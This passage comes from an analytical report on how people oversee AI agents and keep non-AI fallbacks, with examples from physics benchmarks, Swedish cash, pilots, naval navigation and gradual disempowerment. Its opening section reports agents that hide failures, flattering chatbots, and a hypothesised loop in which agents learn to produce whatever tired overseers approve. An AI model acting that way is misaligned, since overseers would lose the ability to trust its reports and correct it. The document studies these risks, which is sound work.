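The problem may be worse with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or buying things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who must keep approving its next steps get tired and approve without thinking. They also lose the skills they need to judge the agent, because it does the work they used to practise on. If developers then train the next agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

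The evidence for the steps in this argument varies in quality.

| Claim | Main support | Does it measure oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take risky shortcuts | A study of experienced developers who trusted a coding agent's plan and assumed that code passing its tests was correct | Yes, but not whether their oversight got worse |
| Users stop reading requests for approval | Company documents and users' own accounts | Mostly indirectly |
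| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Studies of other tasks, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI | No |
| More capable systems leave people less able to step in | Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants and cockpits | No, this is an analogy |
| Careless approvals train agents to become harder to oversee | Studies of flattering chatbots and of agents that hide failures | No, the full loop is a hypothesis |

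The paper is a position paper. It reports no experiment of its own and describes no study that tested the same people's ability to catch an agent's mistakes before and after months of overseeing one. The closest evidence is the drop in detection among Polish endoscopists, but those doctors were examining patients without AI, not checking an AI's work. There is some direct evidence that people oversee agents badly, but the claim that overseeing agents makes people steadily worse at it is plausible and untested.

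A firm's response should depend on whether its overseers are overloaded or have lost skill. Fewer and better-timed approval requests should help overloaded overseers immediately, but they would not restore lost skill.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But people might still develop reliable habits for the parts of the work that don't change, such as checking where a payment is going. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

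Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies that don't depend on overseers staying alert. An agent can present related actions as one batch, and software can check anything that needs no judgement. The firm can choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. It can also have them record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that it doesn't sway them. This takes almost as much work as doing the task by hand, so it probably makes sense only for important decisions or a small sample. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The reviewer could have stopped paying attention or simply become quicker, and planted errors would help to show which.

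### When checking is easier than doing

An overseer doesn't always need to be able to do the task. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes a few seconds. When an answer is this much easier to check than to find, people can oversee an AI that is far better at the work than they are.

Machine-checked mathematics is the strongest example of people overseeing work they couldn't do themselves. AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Chandra, Mahajan et al., *TheoPhysEval*, 2026). OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 with a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can still run the checker. The mathematician then has to confirm that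 the formal statement expresses the original question, which takes real knowledge but much less work than solving the problem.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker in such cases, because the computer that checks the work doesn't get bored and people need to watch only a small, stable part of the process. Software can check only part of most office work. It can confirm that a customer's insurance policy was in force and that the sums add up, but not that the customer is telling the truth about a burst pipe.

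AI can also help people check other AI. When Chandra and colleagues graded physics answers, an automated analysis found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers adjusted the marking to allow for different choices. A person marking those answers might not have noticed the problem for weeks.

However, an extra checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If they miss the same errors, they still catch only 60%. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests AI on 82 unsolved questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, acknowledges that its evaluators have no established answers to compare with and may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong. The paper recommends supplementing their judgments with formal proofs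 and reproduced calculations. The risk of shared errors is also a reason to keep some human reviewers even if AI reviewers are more accurate on average, since people probably miss different errors.

### When judging stays hard

Checking is much harder when nobody can prove which answer is right. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers judged AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After it, agreement was 68% for judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some of the earlier disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some came from misreading a proposal.

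These people were good at research but still disagreed about which research was worth doing. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, which raised estimated human agreement to 77%. The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Nearly all of them did about as well as chance.

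Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Being very good at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement about research proposals, either in AI models or in people.

The result is a limited measure of judgement because the labels are experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

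When neither people nor AI can reliably tell which proposals deserve funding, the only sure test may be to run some of the experiments, which could take months.

### When the AI is better than its overseers

Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 wrong, but when they rechecked them with the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers were right in every such case.

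An overseer who relied on the original answer key would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that human intervention can introduce risks of its own, and this becomes more likely as the AI gets better. But the same cases show that experts can judge an answer they failed to reach themselves. When they went back to the problem after a disagreement, they could see that Astra was right.

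Weaker models made some errors that an expert would easily spot, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer errors, and they were subtler. In one problem, it used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data specified in the question. As AI improves, errors may become rarer but harder to find. For example, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors today might catch only 30% of the next model's.

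People can still be useful overseers if they work independently. Suppose an AI is right on 980 of 1,000 problems and an expert on 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the expert alone will be wrong on 98 problems, the AI alone on 18, and both on 2. If they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 118 problems, including all 20 that the AI got wrong. An expert who always overruled the AI would raise the number of errors from 20 to 100. But someone who can settle the disagreements correctly will find all the AI's errors.

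This makes the human answer valuable as a second measurement, even though it is less accurate than the AI's. But the expert has to work through the whole problem to produce it, so a firm could afford this only for a sample of cases. Suppose an insurer's handlers independently settled 200 of the 10,000 claims its AI settles each day. If the AI got 10 of the 10,000 wrong each day, the sample would contain an AI error only about once every five days. If the AI's error rate jumped to 5%, the sample would contain about ten errors on the first day. Independent human work can therefore reveal a serious decline, but it will miss most rare errors.

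Handlers in side-by-side coexistence are well placed to check the AI against a sample of claims they settle themselves, because they already work without it. In mixed coexistence, a firm would have to hide the AI's answers from its staff for the sample, and some of them might no longer be able to settle claims without AI. People who learned the job from the AI may also have picked up its mistakes, so their agreement with it would be weak evidence that the AI is right.

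Experts also contribute judgement about which problems to work on. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents aren't good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the problems they invent dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. They also note that some of the test problems would recently have made good first projects for young physicists. Solving such problems is one way people learn which questions are worth asking, so students may need to keep solving them even when an AI could do so for a few dollars.

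For the same reason, firms and researchers may find it harder to get answers produced without AI as more experts use it to solve problems. Some of the experts who contributed problems to the physics test had already used AI tools to help solve them.

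## How have fallbacks been kept working, and at what cost?

A fallback costs almost nothing to write into a plan, but keeping it working means paying for equipment and practice that may go unused for years. Sweden is trying to keep cash usable as a fallback, and airlines and the US Navy are trying to maintain skills that pilots and officers seldom need. Most ideas for maintaining fallbacks for AI-run work are still proposals.

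### Cash in Sweden

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, surveyed 2,008 people in September 2025 and found that only 5% had paid cash for their latest shop purchase (*Payments Report 2026*). The share was 10% in 2023 and 40% fifteen years ago. A Swedish government bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), puts cash at only about one in four shop purchases in 2010. The starting point is uncertain, but cash use fell steeply by either figure.

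The decline in cash use is partly self-reinforcing. About a third of people who have wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused, which gives them less reason to carry it. Nearly ten years ago, two thirds of Swedish retailers said they would stop taking cash by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026).

Sweden's cash supply was disrupted in 2025 without any attack or disaster. Bankomat, a bank-owned company that runs many of the country's cash machines, had relied on Loomis, for several years the only firm transporting cash in Sweden. In mid-2025 Bankomat took over the job itself. The Riksbank's *Continued challenges for cash* (2026) reports that up to 30% of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times between May and September. Some counties had only one or a few working machines.

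The banks still met their legal duty to ensure that 99.7% of people live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. They could do so because ICA supermarkets count and make up about 41% of these places. But an ICA shop gives cash only to customers of two banks, and only if it has enough in the till. The rule also doesn't cover capacity. The regulator calculated that the banks could close 838 cash machines in the three largest cities and still comply. Those cities would then have far fewer machines in a crisis, when everyone might want cash on the same day.

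In March 2026 the Riksbank advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor (€93) in cash per adult, in mixed denominations. It calculated this amount by converting official estimates of food spending to a weekly figure and adding a small margin. At an interest rate of 2%, holding 1,000 kronor in cash costs only 20 kronor a year in lost interest.

But keeping cash at home doesn't keep cash transport companies in business or shop staff used to giving change. The Riksbank therefore also asks people to pay in cash regularly, partly so that they can recognise genuine notes, though it doesn't specify how often. About eight in ten Swedes already have some cash at home, so the advice to use it probably matters more than the advice to hold it. It is also harder to follow, because paying by card is easier.

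### A law that protects what remains

The government's bill also came in March 2026, and parliament passed it that May. The resulting law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires grocery shops and pharmacies with a staffed till to accept cash for payments of up to about 5,900 kronor, with no more than 25 coins. A shop is exempt if taking cash would make it unsafe or cost so much that it could not stay open. It may also refuse cash for a particular sale if it has an acceptable reason.

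No authority supervises the shops' compliance with this duty, there is no fine for breaking it, and customers gain no personal right to pay in cash. The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, advised against the duty. Dagens PS reports that one of the 800 Coop shops will stay cash-free because of repeated robberies.

Sweden's government expected that requiring shops to accept cash would cost them nothing extra, since 97% of grocery retailers in a 2024 trade survey already took it and an official inquiry found no pharmacy that refused it. The financial regulator and several other bodies objected that the bill did not properly account for costs. The bill also requires the large banks to provide change and deposit services suited to businesses, but does not estimate what this will cost them. A grocers' trade body complains that a few companies may end up paying for the whole country's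 cash system.

Requiring these shops to accept cash is cheap because Sweden introduced the duty while nearly all of them still did. If it had waited until most had stopped, those shops would have needed new tills, safes and transport contracts. Skilled work is probably also cheaper to preserve before the skills are lost. For example, an insurer can keep some claims settled by hand at far lower cost if it requires this while it still employs handlers who can do it.

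### A new fallback for card payments

Sweden also gained a card-based fallback on the day the cash law came into force. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) describes an agreement with banks, card networks and retailers that lets adults buy food, medicine and fuel by card when data connections are down. The shop's terminal accepts the payment without contacting the bank. The designers aimed to cover disruptions of up to seven days.

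Offline card payment is a different fallback from cash. It needs a working terminal with power, while cash can still change hands in a long power cut. But it doesn't depend on lorries delivering notes, so it would have been useful if data connections had failed during Bankomat's troubles. Having both is safer than having only one because they fail for different reasons.

The offline system also works only if people have a physical card with them and remember its PIN. In Sweden, 18% of people made their latest shop purchase with a card stored in their phone, and someone who always pays that way may have forgotten the PIN or left the card at home. If offline card payments succeed, they could also weaken cash as a fallback, because shops and politicians might decide it is no longer necessary. Both measures are only five months old, so there is little evidence of how well they would work in a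 long outage.

### Flying by hand

Pilots need to practise manual flying to stay able to take over from automatic systems. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, including the whole departure and arrival at least periodically. It also encourages pilots to practise with different combinations of automatic systems switched off. The guidance is not legally binding.

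The guidance sets no number of hours and warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. This is reasonable, because a bad quota could push pilots to fly by hand in poor conditions to meet it. But it is hard to check whether advice to "encourage" practice is being followed, and a busy pilot can put off practising indefinitely. A separate US rule requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which may involve only a few minutes of manual flying.

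Training has firmer requirements. Airline pilots must practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. However, pilots know many of these exercises in advance, and the FAA warns that this may hide their true skill. It recommends adding surprises, or tasks such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual automatic aids.

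The guidance draws on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that weak manual flying is dangerous but not that following the guidance improves pilots' manual flying. The closest evidence that it does is the German finding that pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely. A direct test would compare pilots at airlines that follow the guidance with pilots at airlines that don't.

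### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, a fallback for satellite navigation, and later resumed. In celestial navigation, an officer measures the angles of the sun or stars with a sextant and calculates the ship's position. The Navy ended this training for officers at civilian universities in 2000 and at the Naval Academy in 2006. Satellite navigation can place a ship to within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be off by several miles, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*.

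KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the Navy resumed training ship navigators in celestial navigation in 2011 and that the Academy followed in 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributes the decision to the growing threat of cyberattacks. An instructor at the Academy said that new lieutenants had missed the subject because the Navy hadn't taught it for about ten years. The gap was short enough that the Navy still had plenty of older officers who had learned it, whereas after forty years it would have had to find teachers elsewhere.

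The amount of training varies. Academy students got three hours of lectures and exercises, while a course for officers at the Surface Warfare School had 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator. A photograph published by the U.S. Department of War shows that sextant practice was still part of the Navy's surface navigation course in May 2026.

Newly learned skills can fade within months, so the number of hours officers were taught doesn't show whether they could find a ship's position without satellite navigation two years later. A three-hour course probably teaches them that a backup method exists and roughly how it works. That could help them relearn it from a manual during a long outage, but it wouldn't let them use it on the night the outage began. The Navy would learn more by switching off satellite navigation during an exercise and measuring the error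 in each officer's estimate of the ship's position.

### Running a plant for 72 hours without AI

One proposal would apply this kind of test to AI by requiring a chemical plant to prove that it could run safely for 72 hours with its AI switched off, using its current staff. Most plants that use AI have it advise operators or adjust settings, on top of ordinary control systems. Some have gone further, and in Japan an AI system controlled part of a chemical plant by itself for 35 days. Separate safety systems can still shut equipment down within seconds, whatever the AI does. But operators who have relied on AI for years may no longer know how to keep the plant running without it.

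Under the proposal, the plant would decide in advance what should make its staff switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. There are three kinds of trigger:

- The AI is receiving bad data or behaving strangely, for example by making a temperature swing up and down.
- The plant is approaching the pressure, temperature or other limits at which its safety systems would shut it down.
- An operator thinks something is wrong, or security staff suspect that an attacker has tampered with the AI.

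Named people would have the authority to act. The operator at the controls could declare an AI emergency without asking the team that runs the AI. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut down the plant. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

The plant would also set a target time for reaching safe manual control, such as 30 minutes, and run drills to measure whether its staff could meet it. The staff would bring the AI back only after they had found the cause of the problem. At first the AI would only give advice, while people ran the plant and compared that advice with their own decisions.

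Measuring the time is the most useful part of the proposal, because it can show that a manager's estimate is wrong. A plant that expects to stabilise a unit in 15 minutes may find that it takes two hours. So far, the proposal is based on an imagined exercise and comparisons with other industries, so nobody knows how many plants would fail.

The 72 hours are also somewhat arbitrary. A plant could pass with its best shift on duty and weeks to prepare, so the drill should come without warning and include ordinary crews. Some organisations could also pass without doing much. An insurer might let most claims wait for three days, then fail badly in the third week. A better test for an insurer would be whether it could keep up with urgent claims for a month.

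### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override its decisions, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. For most systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

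The duty to find competent overseers is mainly in Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act doesn't specify how much competence is enough or how often to test it.

These articles cover noticing faults, judging outputs and stopping the system. They don't require anyone to be able to do the work without AI or to teach it to newcomers, so an organisation could comply fully while losing both abilities. The high-risk list also leaves out a lot of office work. It includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, for example, but not AI that settles ordinary claims.

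Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Which skills each method keeps

An organisation that wants to do more than the law requires has three main options, which maintain different skills. It can schedule regular work with the AI off, run drills, or reserve a share of the work for people to always do without AI.

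| Skill | Scheduled AI-free work | Drills | Protected human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault in the AI | A little, by showing what normal cases look like | Well, if the drill includes hidden faults | Indirectly, by providing results to compare with the AI's |
| Judging an output | Well, for the kinds of case people practise on | A little | Well, among those who do the work |
| Stopping the process | Hardly at all, because the switch-off is planned | Best | Hardly at all |
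| Running it by hand | Fairly well, across all staff | Briefly, but under realistic pressure | Best, among a few people |
| Training others | Poorly, unless beginners get extra cases | Hardly at all | Best, if beginners get suitable cases |

The earlier model of part-time practice gives a rough comparison of having everyone do some work without AI and having some staff never use it. The model's numbers are invented, and this example assumes people forget slowly. If everyone works without AI one day a week, their skill settles at 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a fifth of the staff never use AI and the rest always do, the total amount of unaided work is the same, but the fifth settle at 0.91 and the others eventually fall to zero. A three-day drill once a year does very little as practice and would leave skill at about 0.12.

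The weekly day without AI seems better for an emergency because everyone could help, but in the model it never brings trainees to the skill of 0.7 they need to qualify. The arrangement could work well for twenty years and then fail as the people who learned the job full-time retired. A firm that has to outlast its current staff needs some people doing the work full-time without AI, even if it also has AI-free days. It also needs drills, because neither full-time human work nor AI-free days show whether anyone knows who is allowed to switch the AI off.

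### What a fallback is worth

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance each year of failing so badly that it would cause $500 million in losses, and a fallback would cut those losses to $200 million. The fallback saves $300 million once every fifty years on average, so it is worth at most $6 million a year. The general formula is

V = p × q × (L − F)

Here p is the yearly chance of failure, L is the loss without a fallback, F is the loss with one, and q is the chance that the fallback works when needed. The fallback is worth $6 million a year only if q is 1. An untested fallback with a 50% chance of working is worth $3 million a year. Drills that raise that chance to 90% are worth $2.4 million a year.

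The result also depends heavily on p, the yearly chance of failure, which is usually a guess. If p is 0.5% rather than 2%, even a perfect fallback is worth only $1.5 million. A company that could not survive a large loss might sensibly pay more than the calculated value, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

Suppose the fallback is 30 extra claims handlers who each cost $100,000 a year and do work that the AI could do for almost nothing. The fallback costs $3 million a year, and a reliable one is worth $6 million a year to society. But if the insurer would get only $100 million of the $300 million saved, and customers and other businesses would get the rest, the fallback is worth only $2 million a year to the insurer, so the insurer would turn it down.

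The gap is even wider if the loss could bankrupt the company. A fallback that cut a loss from $500 million to $200 million would not help the owners of an insurer worth $200 million, because either loss would bankrupt it. They would have no financial reason to keep the fallback unless someone required it or paid for it.

Companies can also rely on each other's reserves. The American hospitals hit by ransomware used staff and beds at neighbouring hospitals, which they hadn't paid for. If every hospital planned to do this, none would keep spare staff or beds.

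Competition could also encourage firms to keep a fallback, since an insurer that kept paying claims while its rivals' AI was down could win many of their customers. But this incentive is weak if failures are rare, because the insurer would have higher costs than its rivals for decades without any benefit. Managers who expect to leave within five years have even less reason to pay for a fallback.

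Governments can close the gap by requiring fallbacks or paying for them. Sweden does some of both. It puts duties on shops and banks, and the Riksbank has opened two offices where cash companies can collect and return notes. The Riksbank also lets those companies store its notes and coins at their own sites, which cuts their costs. For AI-run work, a requirement that applied to every firm in an industry would stop careful firms from losing business to careless ones. But compliance should depend on whether the fallback works. Insurers could meet a rule to employ a minimum number of human handlers without having a working fallback, just as banks met Sweden's distance rule while many cash machines were empty or closed.

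### Who bears the risk of practice

Practising without AI can harm the people an organisation serves. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by about eight percentage points. If a clinic with 1,000 patients a year turned its AI off one day in five, about 200 of them would be examined without it. Based on the trials, doctors would find adenomas in about 16 fewer of those patients than they would with AI. The patients whose adenomas were missed would be worse off so that doctors could stay in practice, and the benefit would go mostly to other people, if the AI ever failed.

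The harm might be smaller, since the Polish clinics saw no such benefit from AI. But the objection gets stronger as AI improves, because patients examined without it lose more. A patient could reasonably refuse to be examined on the AI-free day, and it would be hard to justify not telling patients which day that is.

The clinic can often avoid most of this harm by having the doctor work first and then showing them what the AI found. The doctor gets unaided practice and immediate feedback, and the patient still gets the AI's help. Working in this order takes more time, and doctors who know that the AI will catch their mistakes may not try as hard. An insurer can do this even more easily, because a colleague can compare the claims handler's answer with the AI's before the insurer pays.

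Pilots can practise handling the most dangerous failures safely in a simulator. On real flights, the FAA asks captains to consider the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience before flying by hand. This protects passengers, but it also means that pilots will do most of their manual flying in good conditions. Because automation often fails in bad conditions, pilots have to use the simulator to practise flying by hand in them.

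## Would losing the ability to take work back matter in the long run?

Losing the ability to take work back would leave people without a fallback if machines failed, but it could matter even if machines never failed. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, and someone whose work nobody needs has less to bargain with. Still, societies have given up many old skills and become richer and healthier, so losing a skill isn't always bad.

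### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden failure and without any AI seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions can't run without human work and thought.
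3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the institutions drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence decisions, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

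A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and a government that relies on income tax needs people who earn. If it had AI soldiers and could tax AI-run companies, it would need neither. Culture may depend on human work in a similar way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's notes on the paper, highlights the point that cultures have had to keep people productive, and that AI labour would remove this limit.

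Competition explains why people might let this happen. An insurer that keeps its claims handlers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a country that slows its economy to keep people in work may fall behind its neighbours. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. In its model, people also get worse at judging AI's results as they rely on it more, so they may be slow to see the harm. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because whoever obeys them is at a disadvantage to rivals who don't.

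The closest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people. Many of them give citizens little say. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is a well-run democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Retired people also get pensions and medical care in many countries, although few employers need their work. They have votes, and relatives who do work, so they don't disprove the argument. But their treatment suggests that law, habit and affection can protect people for a long time after their work is no longer needed.

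In a shorter statement of the argument, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that "most of the reason" civilisation serves human interests is that people are useful to it. Nobody has measured how large a part this usefulness plays, and the case for alarm depends heavily on the answer.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own needs. Relative disempowerment seems much more likely as long as people still do a good part of the work.

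### Enfeeblement

An older worry is that people will become less capable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* (2019), and warned that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" (quoted in Rousse, 2026, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*). In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because civilisation would have fallen apart if they hadn't. Once machines can do the work, that reason for learning disappears.

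*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. As society's problems become faster and more complicated, relying on AI even more may be the only practical way to deal with them. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger propose tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and similar abilities so that people would notice a widespread decline. These measures could miss the loss of a particular skill, such as running a chemical plant by hand.

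Enfeeblement is the loss of skills, while gradual disempowerment is the loss of influence that comes when nobody needs people's work. Skilled doctors and engineers could lack influence if nobody hired or listened to them, and a wealthy heir may have plenty of influence without any useful skills. Regular work without AI would help people keep their skills but do little to preserve their influence, because practice that no institution depends on gives them no bargaining power.

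Rousse thinks people could lose more than skill. If AI drafts their arguments and handles their promises to one another, they may get out of the habit of working out what matters to them. This is a philosophical argument with no data behind it. If it is right, people could stop wanting to take work back even if they still had the skill to do so.

### What a remaining human share protects

Partial adoption slows the loss of influence, since institutions still need some human work. People keep more influence when they are harder to replace. Suppose people do 5% of the work of supplying a city with electricity, and no machine can do that part. They can demand a lot, because the city would lose power if they stopped. If they instead do 30% of the work, but only because AI would cost slightly more, they have little room to make demands, since any large pay rise would make AI cheaper.

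*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a model in which work never returns to people once AI becomes cheaper, unless something else changes, such as their skills, the risks of AI or the rules. Economists often reply that hiring a person is always profitable at some wage. But dealing with people may be more trouble than their work is worth, according to an interview with 80,000 Hours. A legal requirement to employ people could help, but it would last only while they had enough political influence to defend it.

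Keeping some of the work human-run also gives people something to compare AI with, but competition can spoil the comparison. If an insurer's AI slowly began to treat poor customers more harshly, a human-run insurer that had to match its prices might do the same.

The share of work still done without AI may matter most for the chance of going back. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person works either with or without AI and tends to copy others who do better. People gain skill when they work without AI and lose it when they use AI. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and work done with AI is worth b. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, the few who give it up start with almost no skill, so they can win others over only if b is below 0.32 under Lambiotte's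 standard settings, or below 0.49 if relearning is twice as fast.

It also matters who holds the remaining expertise. Suppose half the population uses AI, average skill is 0.5 and b is 0.6. If the non-users are experts with a skill of 1 and the AI users have none, people do better working without AI, and AI use starts to fall. If everyone has a skill of 0.5, people do better with AI, and its use starts to rise. Side-by-side coexistence keeps a group of full experts, so it can allow a return to working without AI when mixed coexistence does not, even at the same adoption and average skill. The model leaves out teachers and laws, and the people in it never plan ahead, so returning might be easier in a real society.

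Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more pessimistic and call complete dependence nearly irreversible. In their model, people with little skill learn slowly because they have little to build on. If everyone stops using AI, capability H, on a scale from 0 to 1, recovers according to

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

where α is the speed of learning. Park and colleagues put the timescale of recovery at roughly 100/α. But solving the equation shows that people get from nothing to half of full capability in about 4.6/α. With α at 4 a year, the learning speed in the earlier model of practice, that is 14 months rather than 25 years. What makes the loss last in this model is that people go on choosing AI, since they could relearn fairly quickly if they stopped. The equation also takes teachers, equipment and suitable cases for granted, and the history of breech birth shows that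 these can run out.

Economists have a name for the benefit of keeping a choice open while waiting to learn more. *Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher that calls it quasi-option value. Suppose that handing a public service to AI would gain society $100 million a year if it went well, but there is a 10% chance that the service would slowly stop serving the public and cost $500 million a year. On average the handover is worth $40 million a year, so it looks like a good idea. Keeping the ability to reverse it costs another $20 million a year. If q is the chance that people would notice the problem and reverse course before the losses began, that ability is worth

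0.1 × q × $500 million = $50 million × q

a year. It pays for itself if q is more than 40%. In a blackout or a crash, everyone knows that something has gone wrong. A slow decline in how well a service treats people is much easier to miss, so q could be well below 40% even where people have kept all their skills.

The decline can be harder to see when people still do some of the work. A city could keep people at every counter while AI drew up its budget, planned its roads and advised its mayor. Judging by the number of jobs they held, people would still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer reflects human values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test than counting people, which is whether they could reverse a handover in practice, whatever their formal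 rights.

### Reasons not to worry

Few people regret that they can't shoe a horse or set type by hand. The same will be true of today's skills only if the replacement keeps working, or if somebody can rebuild the skill when it doesn't. The US Navy could rebuild its skill in celestial navigation because older officers still knew it. The comparison also leaves out disempowerment, because blacksmiths' grandchildren found other work that employers needed people to do, and AI may leave less of it.

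AI systems could also oversee other AI systems, which might make human overseers unnecessary. This assumes that the AI overseers don't share the faults of the systems they oversee, and that whoever instructs the overseers wants what the public wants. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, since the owner may be a company or government that no longer needs the public.

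A stronger objection is that keeping people in a process can lead to deaths and lost wealth. Doctors would miss some patients' adenomas on a clinic's AI-free day, and the economic stakes could be enormous. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calculates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in rich countries would be worth $13.5 quadrillion in present value, or $9.4 quadrillion if the change took ten years to phase in. The difference is more than fifty times the yearly world output used in that calculation.

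The estimate assumes that AI can deliver this wealth and that everyone would share in it, and Russell sets the political difficulties aside. Keeping people in a few functions also doesn't have to slow everything else. A country could require human judges and human control of its power grid while letting AI design medicines as fast as it can.

Societies may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would organise against the change. Sweden's cash law is a small example of a society acting before a fallback disappeared. The objection holds only if people notice the loss while they still have enough influence to act. Jedlička also expects that AI could bring serious social conflict, so the objection makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't show that the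 future would be safe.

### How far the older cases apply

Earlier machines mostly took over one task at a time. A driver who never learned to use a clutch can still steer and read the road, and a teller who lost work to a banking app could look for another office job. People could also rebuild a lost craft using general skills that other trades still practised. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) notes that industrialisation made many jobs less skilled but raised demand for a smaller number of highly skilled workers.

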